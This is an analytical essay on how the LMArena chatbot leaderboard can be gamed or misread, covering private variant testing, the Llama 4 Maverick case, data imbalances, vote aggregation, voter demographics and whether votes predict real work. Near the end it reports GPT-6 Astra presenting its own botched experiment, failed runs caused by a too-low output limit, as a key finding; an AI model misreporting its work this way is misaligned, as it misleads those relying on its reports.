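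The earlier evidence on polish suggests that a developer who lets votes choose among variants that differ in length and accuracy will often pick longer answers over more accurate ones, because a typical advantage in length was worth more points than a clear advantage in accuracy. Style control now removes much of the reward for length from the text ranking, but it does not remove the reward for agreeing with users.

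Testing many variants may also be unfair to other developers. In the example above, a company whose variants averaged 40 points below its rival's single entry could match that entry's score by testing 50 variants and choosing the best. Arena can answer that it ranks models, not companies, and that the chosen model earned its score. That answer is reasonable for someone choosing a model for the kind of chat Arena hosts, but less satisfactory for an investor or journalist who takes the top place as a sign of which company builds the best models.

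Willison wants each leading model to have a footnote giving the number of variants its developer tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. If all the variants scored well, the developer has probably built a strong family of models, but a single high score among many ordinary ones would suggest that it was searching for whatever pleased the voters.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can tune one model for voters and release a different one, as Meta did with Llama 4 in April 2025. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed this was the open-weight model Meta had released, but found that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had been winning battles.

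Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which that version consistently gave longer, more engaging answers than the concise public one. In an accompanying statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

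Meta was less direct, telling The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model, as reported in Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Heise points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. But there was no notice that the result did not apply to the downloadable model.

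Arena then tested the downloadable model. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. A social media post of 11 April, quoted in the article, put it in 32nd place.

Luck is unlikely to explain a drop as large as this one, from second to 32nd. The drop is the best public evidence of how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for Arena's voters, but style may not be the only cause, since Meta has not published everything that differed between the two versions. The case also goes further than best-of-N selection, where a developer tests many variants and releases the winner, because the model Meta offered for download was not the one that earned the score.

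### Learning from other people's prompts

Battles also give developers data. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, and can use them to learn what voters ask. When an outside firm hosts the model, the developer has often had to rely on public data or request 20% of its model's conversations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena's data, respectively, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Each battle sends the same prompt to two models, so a fifth of the data could include the prompts from up to two-fifths of the battles.

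Arena objected to an early claim that open-source models accounted for only 8.8%, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The 8.8% covers models under fully permissive licences and leaves out models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licence sets conditions. Adding the 29.7% for those models gives 38.5%, close to Arena's figure. In their NeurIPS presentation, Singh and colleagues attribute the remaining 61.4% to proprietary developers.

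Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena selects each model. On their busiest days, a Google model and an OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the battles that the researchers sampled, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company. These figures are imprecise because the daily samples are small. OpenAI's comes from 34 of 100 battles on 28 February 2025, and Reka's from 5 of 151. Using each company's highest day also favours companies with many models, for the same reason that best-of-N selection does. The totals over a longer period are better evidence that the shares were unequal.

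Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors want to use them. It also gives extra battles to new models, and private variants count as new. A developer that enters several variants therefore collects more prompts and gets more chances at a high score. In the researchers' own test, Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

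To find out whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team had selected from its users' questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. They also tested the versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

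| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena objected to descriptions of this as a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes. The final version of the paper specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard.

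ArenaHard normally ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters, with a correlation of 98.6%. But a test can match votes closely across ordinary models and still overrate one that has trained on similar material. If Arena votes shifted as much as the ArenaHard score, a rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale, though nobody has shown that the extra training would raise a model's Arena score by anywhere near that much.

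It is also unclear whether the model only learned to suit Arena. Singh and colleagues think so, because its MMLU results hardly changed. But MMLU tests knowledge, and a model can get better at writing a letter to a landlord without learning new facts. Finding out would require other people to judge the models' answers to everyday requests from outside Arena.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluators, had already described the danger that models would fit the formats and subjects popular on Arena too closely. Repeated prompts make this easier. In 197,217 conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of the prompts were copies or close copies of others from the same month, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared word for word in January. Arena filters out many repeats of very common prompts, which limits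 the gain from preparing answers to them, but past prompts still show developers what kinds of question to expect.

### Retired models and changing questions

Arena removes older models from battles to make room for new ones. In spring 2025 it officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. They describe all 205 as silently retired. That total seems to include the officially listed models, because the paper's separate rates for official and unannounced retirements together account for about 205. Arena probably dropped closer to 165 without notice. Retirement affected just under 90% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

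A retired model's score can become outdated when people start asking different kinds of questions, as they did on Arena. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was unusually good at Russian but was retired in 2023 would have a score based almost entirely on other languages, so it would rank lower than it should on the newer mix of prompts.

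The researchers simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four invented models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. Over 2,000 battles the mix shifted from the first kind to the second, and retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the other three. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement has distorted Arena's, because the researchers chose win rates that differed sharply between the tasks.

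Retiring models from the list favours companies that release new ones often, because their latest entries are always judged on the current mix of questions. A developer cannot use this to game the list, though, because it cannot retire a rival's model.

### What Arena has changed since

The researchers made five recommendations, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* summarises on Cohere's website. By 2026 Arena had adopted one of them:

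| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the results of every variant tested | Developers receive the results of unreleased models in private |
| Limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, subject to capacity |
| Retire the weakest 30% within each type of licence | Arena decides, with examples of possible reasons |
| Choose the pairings that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
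| List every retired model | A public list covers models retired from battles |

In its first revised policy, issued on 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) stated that all developers could test multiple variants. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, Arena would mark the new model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. The label warned readers but did not necessarily remove the part of the score that came from luck. If Arena added 2,000 new votes to 3,000 earlier ones, three-fifths of that lucky gain would remain, or about 9 of the 14 points in the example with 50 copies.

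The version that Arena adopted in April 2026 is stricter in that it marks a score as preliminary whenever the votes came from before the release, no matter how many variants the developer tested. But it is vaguer about fresh votes, requiring only "enough" of them without giving a number.

The new rules address what happened with Maverick. A developer can still get a public score shortly before a general release, but it has to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must make the model available within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the list until it can test the model again. These rules don't prevent a developer from testing 50 variants and releasing the one that scores highest.

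The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A developer could therefore have changed how its model behaved on Arena without further training, for instance by asking for warmer answers. The version on Arena's site in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes this permission, but it does not prohibit the practice.

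Private variants could still appear in as many as 80% of the site's battles, because only 20% have to be between two publicly available models.

Arena has discarded a model's early votes at least once. On 12 July 2026, according to its changelog, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its lists using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason, and there is no evidence that private testing was the cause. But if Arena scored every model using only votes cast after its release, it would entirely remove the effect of luck in choosing which model to release based on private test scores. Confidence intervals would be wider for the first few weeks.

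### Who pays for the ranking

Arena's funding has changed even more than its rules. In 2024 it depended on donated money, cloud computing and model access, which LMSYS described as having no strings attached. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025. By May, according to Arena, its investors included Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm.

In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin reports that annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay by usage, so this revenue may not recur. Investors valued the company at nearly $2 billion in January 2026 and, IT之家 reported, at $3.1 billion in October.

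Some of Arena's customers are developers whose models it ranks, which gives the company a reason to keep them satisfied. It also makes many decisions that affect their ranks, including how many variants it has capacity to test, which models get extra battles, which votes to discard and when to retire a model. When it changed how it scores agents in September and October 2026, it wrote that it wanted "the community and our customers" to understand why.

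The paid service may also help a developer improve its rank without any favour from Arena, because a company that buys a detailed analysis of what Arena's users like can train its next model to suit them. Arena would again call this improvement, but that again depends on whether those users prefer better work or only more pleasing answers. Chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos says that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Surge AI and Scale AI, which help developers refine their models. Each of these companies has published either criticism of voters' tastes or rankings that rival Arena's, so their findings come from competitors.

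There is no public evidence that any developer has bought a higher rank. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to prevent it, because a ranking known to be for sale would lose the influence that makes Arena's data valuable. But outsiders have limited ways to check. In May 2025 Arena promised that from July it would publish all the votes behind its public ranking so that anyone could reproduce it, but its 2026 policies promise only a fraction of the data. Even the full set of ranking votes would not show how many private variants a developer had tested before choosing one. Arena could publish that number without releasing any conversations.

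## Whose preferences does the ranking express?

Even without rigged votes or private variants, Arena's ranking would reflect only the preferences of the people who vote there, on the questions they ask. It also depends on how the calculation combines votes when voters disagree.

### Who votes, and about what

Arena has published much more about its prompts than about its voters. English made up 77% of conversations in the site's first nine months, but its share has since fallen. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses two sets of votes that Arena released from 2024 and 2025, in which 128,784 of the 241,768 battles (53%) were in English.

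A language model sorted most of those English prompts by purpose, labelling 38% as requests for information, 19% as writing, 16% as practical guidance and 13% as coding. Jung and colleagues sorted the 2025 votes in all languages and put about 30% of prompts under software and AI, a category broader than coding because it includes servers, networks and questions about AI models themselves. They also found 205 versions of a question about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", which people ask mainly to test a model. This fits the founders' expectation that hobbyists and researchers would do much of the voting.

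The published votes do not include voters' ages or occupations. Fradkin and colleagues note that only some battles can be linked to the same voter, mostly within one sitting. Arena offers rankings for particular professions, but it sorts the votes by prompt. A tenant's question about housing law could therefore count towards a legal ranking even if no lawyer had voted.

Scale AI does have information about its users' jobs. According to Scale Labs, its research arm, a language model sorted users into 12 professions by the latest job title on their résumés. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) then compared more than 100,000 battles and found that profession, not only topic, strongly shaped which models people preferred. If that is also true on Arena, sorting by prompt will miss part of the difference between professions.

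### When the majority's favourite comes second

Suppose model A writes blunt letters to landlords, model B writes friendly ones, and model C also writes friendly ones but less well. Of the voters, 60% like bluntness and rank the models A, B, C. The other 40% like friendliness and rank them B, C, A. If every pair meets 100 times and everyone votes by these tastes, the results are:

| Pair | Votes cast | Bradley–Terry fit |
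|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 42–58 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 78–22 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 82–18 |

Model A beats each rival and is the first choice of most voters. But B has 140 wins in total, A has 120 and C has 40, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, 53 points ahead of A. That lead implies that B would beat A 58% of the time, but B loses 60% of their battles.

When all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks competitors by their total wins. This gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40 rank B first, C second and A third. A gets two points from each of the 60, for a total of 120. B gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, for a total of 140, so B wins.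 The Marquis de Condorcet argued instead that a candidate who beats every other candidate one against one should win. Voting theorists call such a candidate the Condorcet winner, and here it is A, because 60 voters prefer A to both B and C.

Either result is defensible. A is the last choice of 40% of voters and B is nobody's last choice, so someone choosing one model for a whole office might sensibly pick B. But most readers of the list would wrongly take B's first place to mean that people usually prefer it to A.

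The order also depends on which other models are on the list. Without C, A leads B by 70 points. Adding C puts B in front, because B wins all its battles against C, while A wins only 60% of its own. C could be an older, weaker version of B from the same company. One addition changes little on a list of hundreds of models, but a company with many similar models on the list could gain noticeably if the people who like their shared style prefer even the weaker ones to a rival.

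For a similar reason, the ranking also depends on how often each pair of models meets. If A and B met ten times as often as the other pairs, a fit that counted every vote equally would put A 54 points ahead of B instead of 53 points behind. Arena's weighting of the votes would put B back in first place, but the ranking would still depend on which models are available to be matched.

### Do topics and languages change the order?

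The example works only because the two groups want different things. Among Arena's voters, disagreement varies by topic. Jung and colleagues compared the ranking for each of 53 topics with the overall ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), building web pages (0.70) and quick factual questions (0.76). Even these correlations show substantial agreement, and chance must account for some of the difference because each topic has far fewer votes than the overall ranking.

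On political questions, voters may judge an answer by whether it takes their side. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes. In 81 battles that had a winner, one answer took a position while the other presented several views. The answer that took a position won 54% of the time, with a confidence interval from 44% to 65%, so the votes show no clear preference for either approach. This average could hide strong but opposite preferences among voters.

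Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the most forceful criticism of a single list in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, and it centres on language. They analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from Arena, covering 52 models and 116 languages, and concluded that the overall ranking is largely misleading, although some of their evidence is weaker than it looks.

They report that most votes cancel out, because another voter chose the opposite way between the same two models. They give the share as nearly two-thirds in one place and 72% in another. But most votes cancel out in any close contest. If the stronger model in each pair wins 64% of the votes, the 36% against it cancel an equal number in its favour, so 72% cancel in total. That would be true even if all voters had the same tastes but judged inconsistently.

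They also call the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable, because only 50 points separated first place from fiftieth in May 2026. They convert that gap to a 53% win rate, but on Arena's scale it is 57%. A small gap can also be measured reliably. If two models are 50 points apart and both scores are accurate to within 5 points, there is no doubt which model is ahead.

The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for single language families. Grok 4, third overall, came last of 52 for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Grouping votes by language produced more extreme scores than grouping them at random, which suggests that language matters. But the researchers accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, which give each of the 52 models about two battles, so one unlucky loss can put a good model at the bottom.

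### Five rankings instead of one

As a remedy, Moondra and colleagues propose a small set of rankings that together fit most votes. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winner at least a certain chance of winning, such as 65%. They report that five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking.

This comparison greatly favours the set, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. Any ranking with wide gaps between the models would cover every vote if paired with its reverse, because one of the two would confidently predict each winner. But the pair would not help anyone choose a model. One of the paper's sets of five combines rankings from Thai votes, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian questions about specialist knowledge. These are unlikely to represent the five main tastes of Arena's mostly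 English-speaking voters. The researchers also fitted and tested the rankings on the same votes. A fairer test would assign each voter a ranking in advance, based on their language and topic, and measure how well it predicted new votes.

Their suggestion of a small set of *models* is more useful. They estimate that six models chosen for variety would suit about twice as many votes as the top six on the overall list. The estimate relies on the same small groups, but there is good reason to expect some gain, because three of the top five models in their overall ranking were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who tried the top five would have tried nearly the same model three times.

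### A ranking for each voter

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 people. These were the most active voters in an early public dataset from Arena, with at least 25 battles each, and made up less than 1% of its 13,383 users. The correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04, or almost none, with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings. The paper concludes that overall rankings fail to capture most people's preferences.

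Much of this disagreement may be noise. The average person in the group had submitted 59 prompts, and there were 20 models, so each model had about six battles per person. A score from six battles has a standard error of roughly 140 points, so people with identical tastes would get very different rankings. The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 also suggests noise, because both methods used the same votes and should have agreed much better with enough of them.

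The researchers also tried to predict people's rankings from the topics they asked about and the way they wrote. For 18 people held back for testing, the predictions had 12% to 35% less error than assuming everyone shared the average ranking. But the researchers had chosen the design of their prediction program by its results on the same 18 people, so it would probably be less accurate for other people.

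### What people ask for in their own words

Researchers can learn more about disagreement if they recruit people whose backgrounds they know. The PRISM dataset, published in 2024, covers 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, with samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that match the census. The workers held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave.

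Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read and classified those descriptions. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Among those who explained what they meant by truth, some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted facts that others might find offensive or unpopular.

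Respondents wanted opposite things on some matters. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on harmful or offensive content, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Only about 5% of all respondents therefore objected to a human manner and about 3% to restrictions, though more might have if asked directly. The percentages are approximate, because two people who classified the same answers agreed only moderately.

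Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that choosing between two answers can't capture conditional preferences, such as the request that a model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A single vote can reflect such a preference, because the voter is judging answers to a particular prompt, but the condition is lost when a ranking averages votes over all prompts.

They also checked 50 of the conversations for errors. Twelve answers contained factual claims, and nine of those answers had at least one mistake. In two cases the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is small, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, and the models are now old. But the cases illustrate that people who want the truth may not recognise it. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning a model until it made something up. Another dismissed correct answers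 about Covid vaccines as propaganda.

### Does a representative sample pick a different winner?

Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, runs the HUMAINE project, which ranks models using a sample designed to represent the population. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes how 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and the United Kingdom talked with 28 models. Prolific weighted the results to match census data, so that a group with too few participants still counted in proportion to its share of the population.

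Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It also led the overall ranking that Moondra and colleagues calculated from votes cast by Arena's volunteers in 2025. The two rankings covered different sets of models and may have disagreed below first place. Still, the shared winner is some evidence that Arena's unusual mix of voters did not distort the top of its ranking that year.

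Age caused more disagreement than any other characteristic in the study, and some models' ranks shifted substantially between age groups. Hugging Face's *HUMAINE*, an introduction to the ranking, reports that some models performed very consistently across groups while others varied much more.

Yet Prolific also reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people's preferences differ. The two findings are compatible. Suppose younger voters choose model A over model B 53% of the time, older voters choose it 47% of the time, and the two groups are equally large. Age then explains less than half a percent of the variation in votes, because people of the same age disagree so often. But A leads B by 21 rating points among younger voters and trails by 21 among older ones, which is more than enough to change the order near the top of Arena's list. So a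 voter's age is a poor predictor of their choice, but the age mix of the voters can still decide which model ranks first.

### What a personal choice is worth

Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much people would gain if a service chose answers to suit each person's tastes. They used 115,396 English votes from Arena to estimate how much voters care about accuracy, length, tables, emojis and other features, and how widely those tastes vary. They then simulated users with different tastes and calculated how often each would prefer an answer chosen to suit them over one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models for the average user.

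| Method | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| Pick the best of the ten for this user, with tastes fully known | 65% |
| Pick the best of the ten for this user, with tastes learned from 40 choices | 60% |
| Give each user one model for everything, with tastes fully known | 55% |
| Give each user one model for everything, with tastes learned from 40 choices | 53% |
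| Use only Gemini, but tell it the user's tastes | 68% |

The simulated users' preferences differed a good deal. The average user slightly preferred an answer with a table, but 42% preferred one without, and 46% disliked emojis. Gemini was not the best single model for 53% of users.

The study's main result is the 65% figure, but the fourth row describes someone who uses a ranking to choose a model. Even if they knew their own tastes perfectly, the best model for them would beat the overall favourite only 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 rating points. To reach 65%, a service has to generate ten answers to every prompt and keep only the best one for the user. Much of that gain comes from having ten answers to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini, picking the best one for the user still won 61% of the time.

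The last row suggests that people need not choose a model based on their taste in style. Someone who dislikes tables can tell a model to leave them out. However, 42% of the gain from such instructions came from links, and the calculation gives broken links the same value as working ones.

All these figures come from simulations, with no new votes. They also assume that a user's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. Since the data rarely links a person's votes over time, some apparent lasting differences between people may be changes in what the same person wants. If so, learning someone's tastes from their past choices would help less than the table suggests.

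### Separate lists, weighted samples and lists built by the user

The simplest remedy is to publish separate rankings, as Arena does for topics and languages. Scale AI's site opened with rankings by region, profession and age group, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Separate rankings help most when a group is large and its needs are distinct. Someone who writes to a model in Arabic has good reason to prefer a ranking from Arabic prompts, if it has enough votes. But dividing the votes among ten equal groups makes each confidence interval about three times as wide, so an interval of ±5 points becomes ±16, which is too wide to tell the leading models apart.

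Weighting the sample, as HUMAINE does, corrects for having too many voters of one kind. It can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded, and it doesn't change how the votes are combined. Even if the voters in the letters example matched the census, B would still finish ahead of A. Recruiting people by group also costs money.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people make their own ranking. Users select topics, decide how much each should count, and see the order change. They can read the prompts behind each topic to check whether they resemble their own work. A company building a tutoring service, for example, could leave out programming and give more weight to history and science. The researchers tried the tool with ten people who had experience developing or comparing AI models, and concluded that it made the evaluation more transparent.

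Such a ranking still reflects only the preferences of the people who voted. The tutoring company would learn which answers to history questions Arena's users preferred, and those users may not be teenagers. Someone who wants a particular model to win could also adjust the weights until it does.

### When one list is enough

A single list is a reasonable summary when the groups behind it mostly agree, and the evidence suggests that they often do. Most of Arena's topics produce rankings similar to the overall one, and a sample weighted to match the census put the same model first as the volunteers did. A single list also gives newcomers somewhere to start before their tastes are known. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, a service that used only the prompt to choose an answer kept the overall favourite for 61% of prompts, even with nine other answers available.

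How far readers can rely on the list depends mainly on the gap between the models they are comparing. A group would need very unusual tastes to rank the GPT-4 of March 2023 above the leader of November 2026. But a group that chose the leader over the runner-up two percentage points less often than the average voter would put the runner-up first. A site could help readers judge this by showing each model's highest and lowest rank across the larger languages and topics beside its score.

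## Does a high preference rank predict useful work?

Someone who shares the tastes of Arena's voters may still want more from a model than a good conversation. For example, a tenant with a broken boiler might ask two models for a letter to the landlord and vote for the one they would rather send. The tenant wants the boiler fixed, but Arena does not record whether the landlord replied.

A preference score should at least predict how similar people will vote on similar prompts, which the Bradley–Terry model is designed to do. It is much less obvious that the score should predict whether people will get more done with a model, or whether a client would accept its work. Researchers can only find out by comparing the votes with other measures.

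### The same models on other lists

凤凰网 reported that Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places in Arena's text ranking for the week ending 22 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 tied with two other models for seventh place, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten.

Benchmark indices, which combine results from many tests into one number, put other models on top that month. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65 (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two models, the second of them from OpenAI, were the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI.

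Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores on Epoch's index for five slightly older models. The table compares them with Arena's text ranking a month later:

| Model | Epoch's index, 23 October | Arena text ranking, 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 5th |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | Not in the first ten |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 | Not in the first ten |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 2nd |
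| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 7th to 9th |

Only 3 points separate these models on Epoch's index, so their order there means little. It is harder to dismiss that none of OpenAI's models are in Arena's first ten. GPT-6.2 Astra was only days old and may not have had enough votes, but GPT-6 Astra had been on Arena's web development list since early September.

Arena's text ranking and the indices disagree partly because of what people ask for. GPT-6 Astra entered Arena's web development ranking in first place, in a week when 凤凰网 listed no OpenAI model in the top ten for text. By late November, Fable 5.2 led the web development ranking by 55 points over Gemini 4 Carbon, which means it would win about 58% of their battles, but Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead in the text ranking. Both rankings come from votes on the same site, so voting itself can't be the whole reason for the disagreement with the indices.

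Many requests may also be too easy to separate the best models. If two models can both write a good letter to a landlord, the vote will depend on something other than ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and recommends Fable 5.2 for long, difficult or complex tasks. Arena's text votes fit this view, with Opus 5.5 scoring 1,506 and Fable 5.2 scoring 1,503.

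Fable 5.2 scored high on the index, but it was slow and expensive. O'Shei reports that it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and generated almost four times as much text as the median model. A company checking its software overnight might accept that, but the tenant would not. The text ranking may therefore be a better guide than the index for quick everyday requests.

The indices also depend on which tests they include. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. More weight on software engineering could have put Fable 5.1 ahead overall. An index made from tests with clear answers also gives little evidence about performance on tasks without them, which were the reason for asking people. Voters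 have therefore not necessarily underrated a model that ranks higher on an index than on Arena.

### What programmers liked and what they finished

A more direct test is to give people an assistant and measure how much they get done. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with 243 programmers and seven language models. Some programmers had a model that completed code as they typed, while others had one that answered questions in a chat window, from which they could copy code.

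The researchers assigned programmers to assistants at random, so a difference in output between groups should reflect the assistant rather than the programmers' skill. One group worked without any model. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) reports 213 programmers and six model set-ups, using two sizes of CodeLlama and a version of GPT-3.5. These figures probably come from an earlier stage of the same study, before the researchers added a seventh model and another 30 people.

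Models with higher benchmark scores made programmers more productive, but a large gap in scores did not bring a proportionally large gain in productivity. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. An assistant that constantly suggests plausible lines of code, for example, may feel helpful even if correcting those lines takes up all the time they saved.

This study is the closest anyone has come to testing the question directly, but each assistant had only about 30 users, and seven models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Each programmer also used a single assistant, whereas an Arena voter compares two answers side by side. The models are now several generations old. The study shows that how much people like an assistant doesn't always match how well they work with it, but it doesn't show how often this happens on Arena.

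### When somebody has to accept the work

In other evaluations, qualified people judge finished work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. It found that the best models of the time were approaching the experts in the quality of their work. Giving a model more context about the task improved its work. Arena's voters often type short requests with little background, so they may not see what a model could do with more context.

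The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, and the index reports how often the AI's work is at least as good. Human Progress quotes the index's announcement that the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that the rate was rising quickly.

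By November 2026 the best result was far higher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 therefore completed about twice as many projects to a professional standard as Opus 5.5, even though Arena's text voters rated the two models equally.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, and had one attempt without human help. Epoch then graded the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee.

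Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is a failing grade, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so 65% does not mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

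Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met its standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's own benchmark index. Arena's web development voters also preferred Fable 5.2, by 58 points, so votes can sometimes reveal a difference in finished work that a benchmark index misses.

Some of the 17 points may be luck. If the gap between the two models varied by 25 points from task to task, the average over 11 tasks would be uncertain by about ±15 points. The evidence that Fable 5.2 did better at Epoch's work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did better by as much as 17 points.

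Another test of professional work even ranked the two models in the opposite order. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. They called Gemini 4 Neon, third in Arena's text ranking, a big improvement for Google but "still overrated". They also criticised GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and preferred fields in which the strongest models are worth their price. The best model depends on the job, so there is no single order of usefulness for Arena to predict.

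### Why these judgements differ from votes

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's grading also depend on human judgement, which is partly a matter of taste. Epoch's staff disliked a chart by Fable 5.1 because it crammed in too much information, and preferred their own designer's simple one. Another organisation might have liked the detail, but Epoch was the client, so its taste was the one that mattered.

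Epoch's graders also do this kind of work themselves and had reason to check it closely. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This would look like an interesting result to anyone who did not look into the failed runs. Arena's voters can check answers too, but few have a reason to spend an hour on it.

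Arena also uses a different standard. Its voters pick the better of two answers, and the winner may still be unusable. Epoch decided beforehand what counted as acceptable work, and the evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare each model's work with a professional's version. Every model can fail by these standards, which cannot happen in a ranking.

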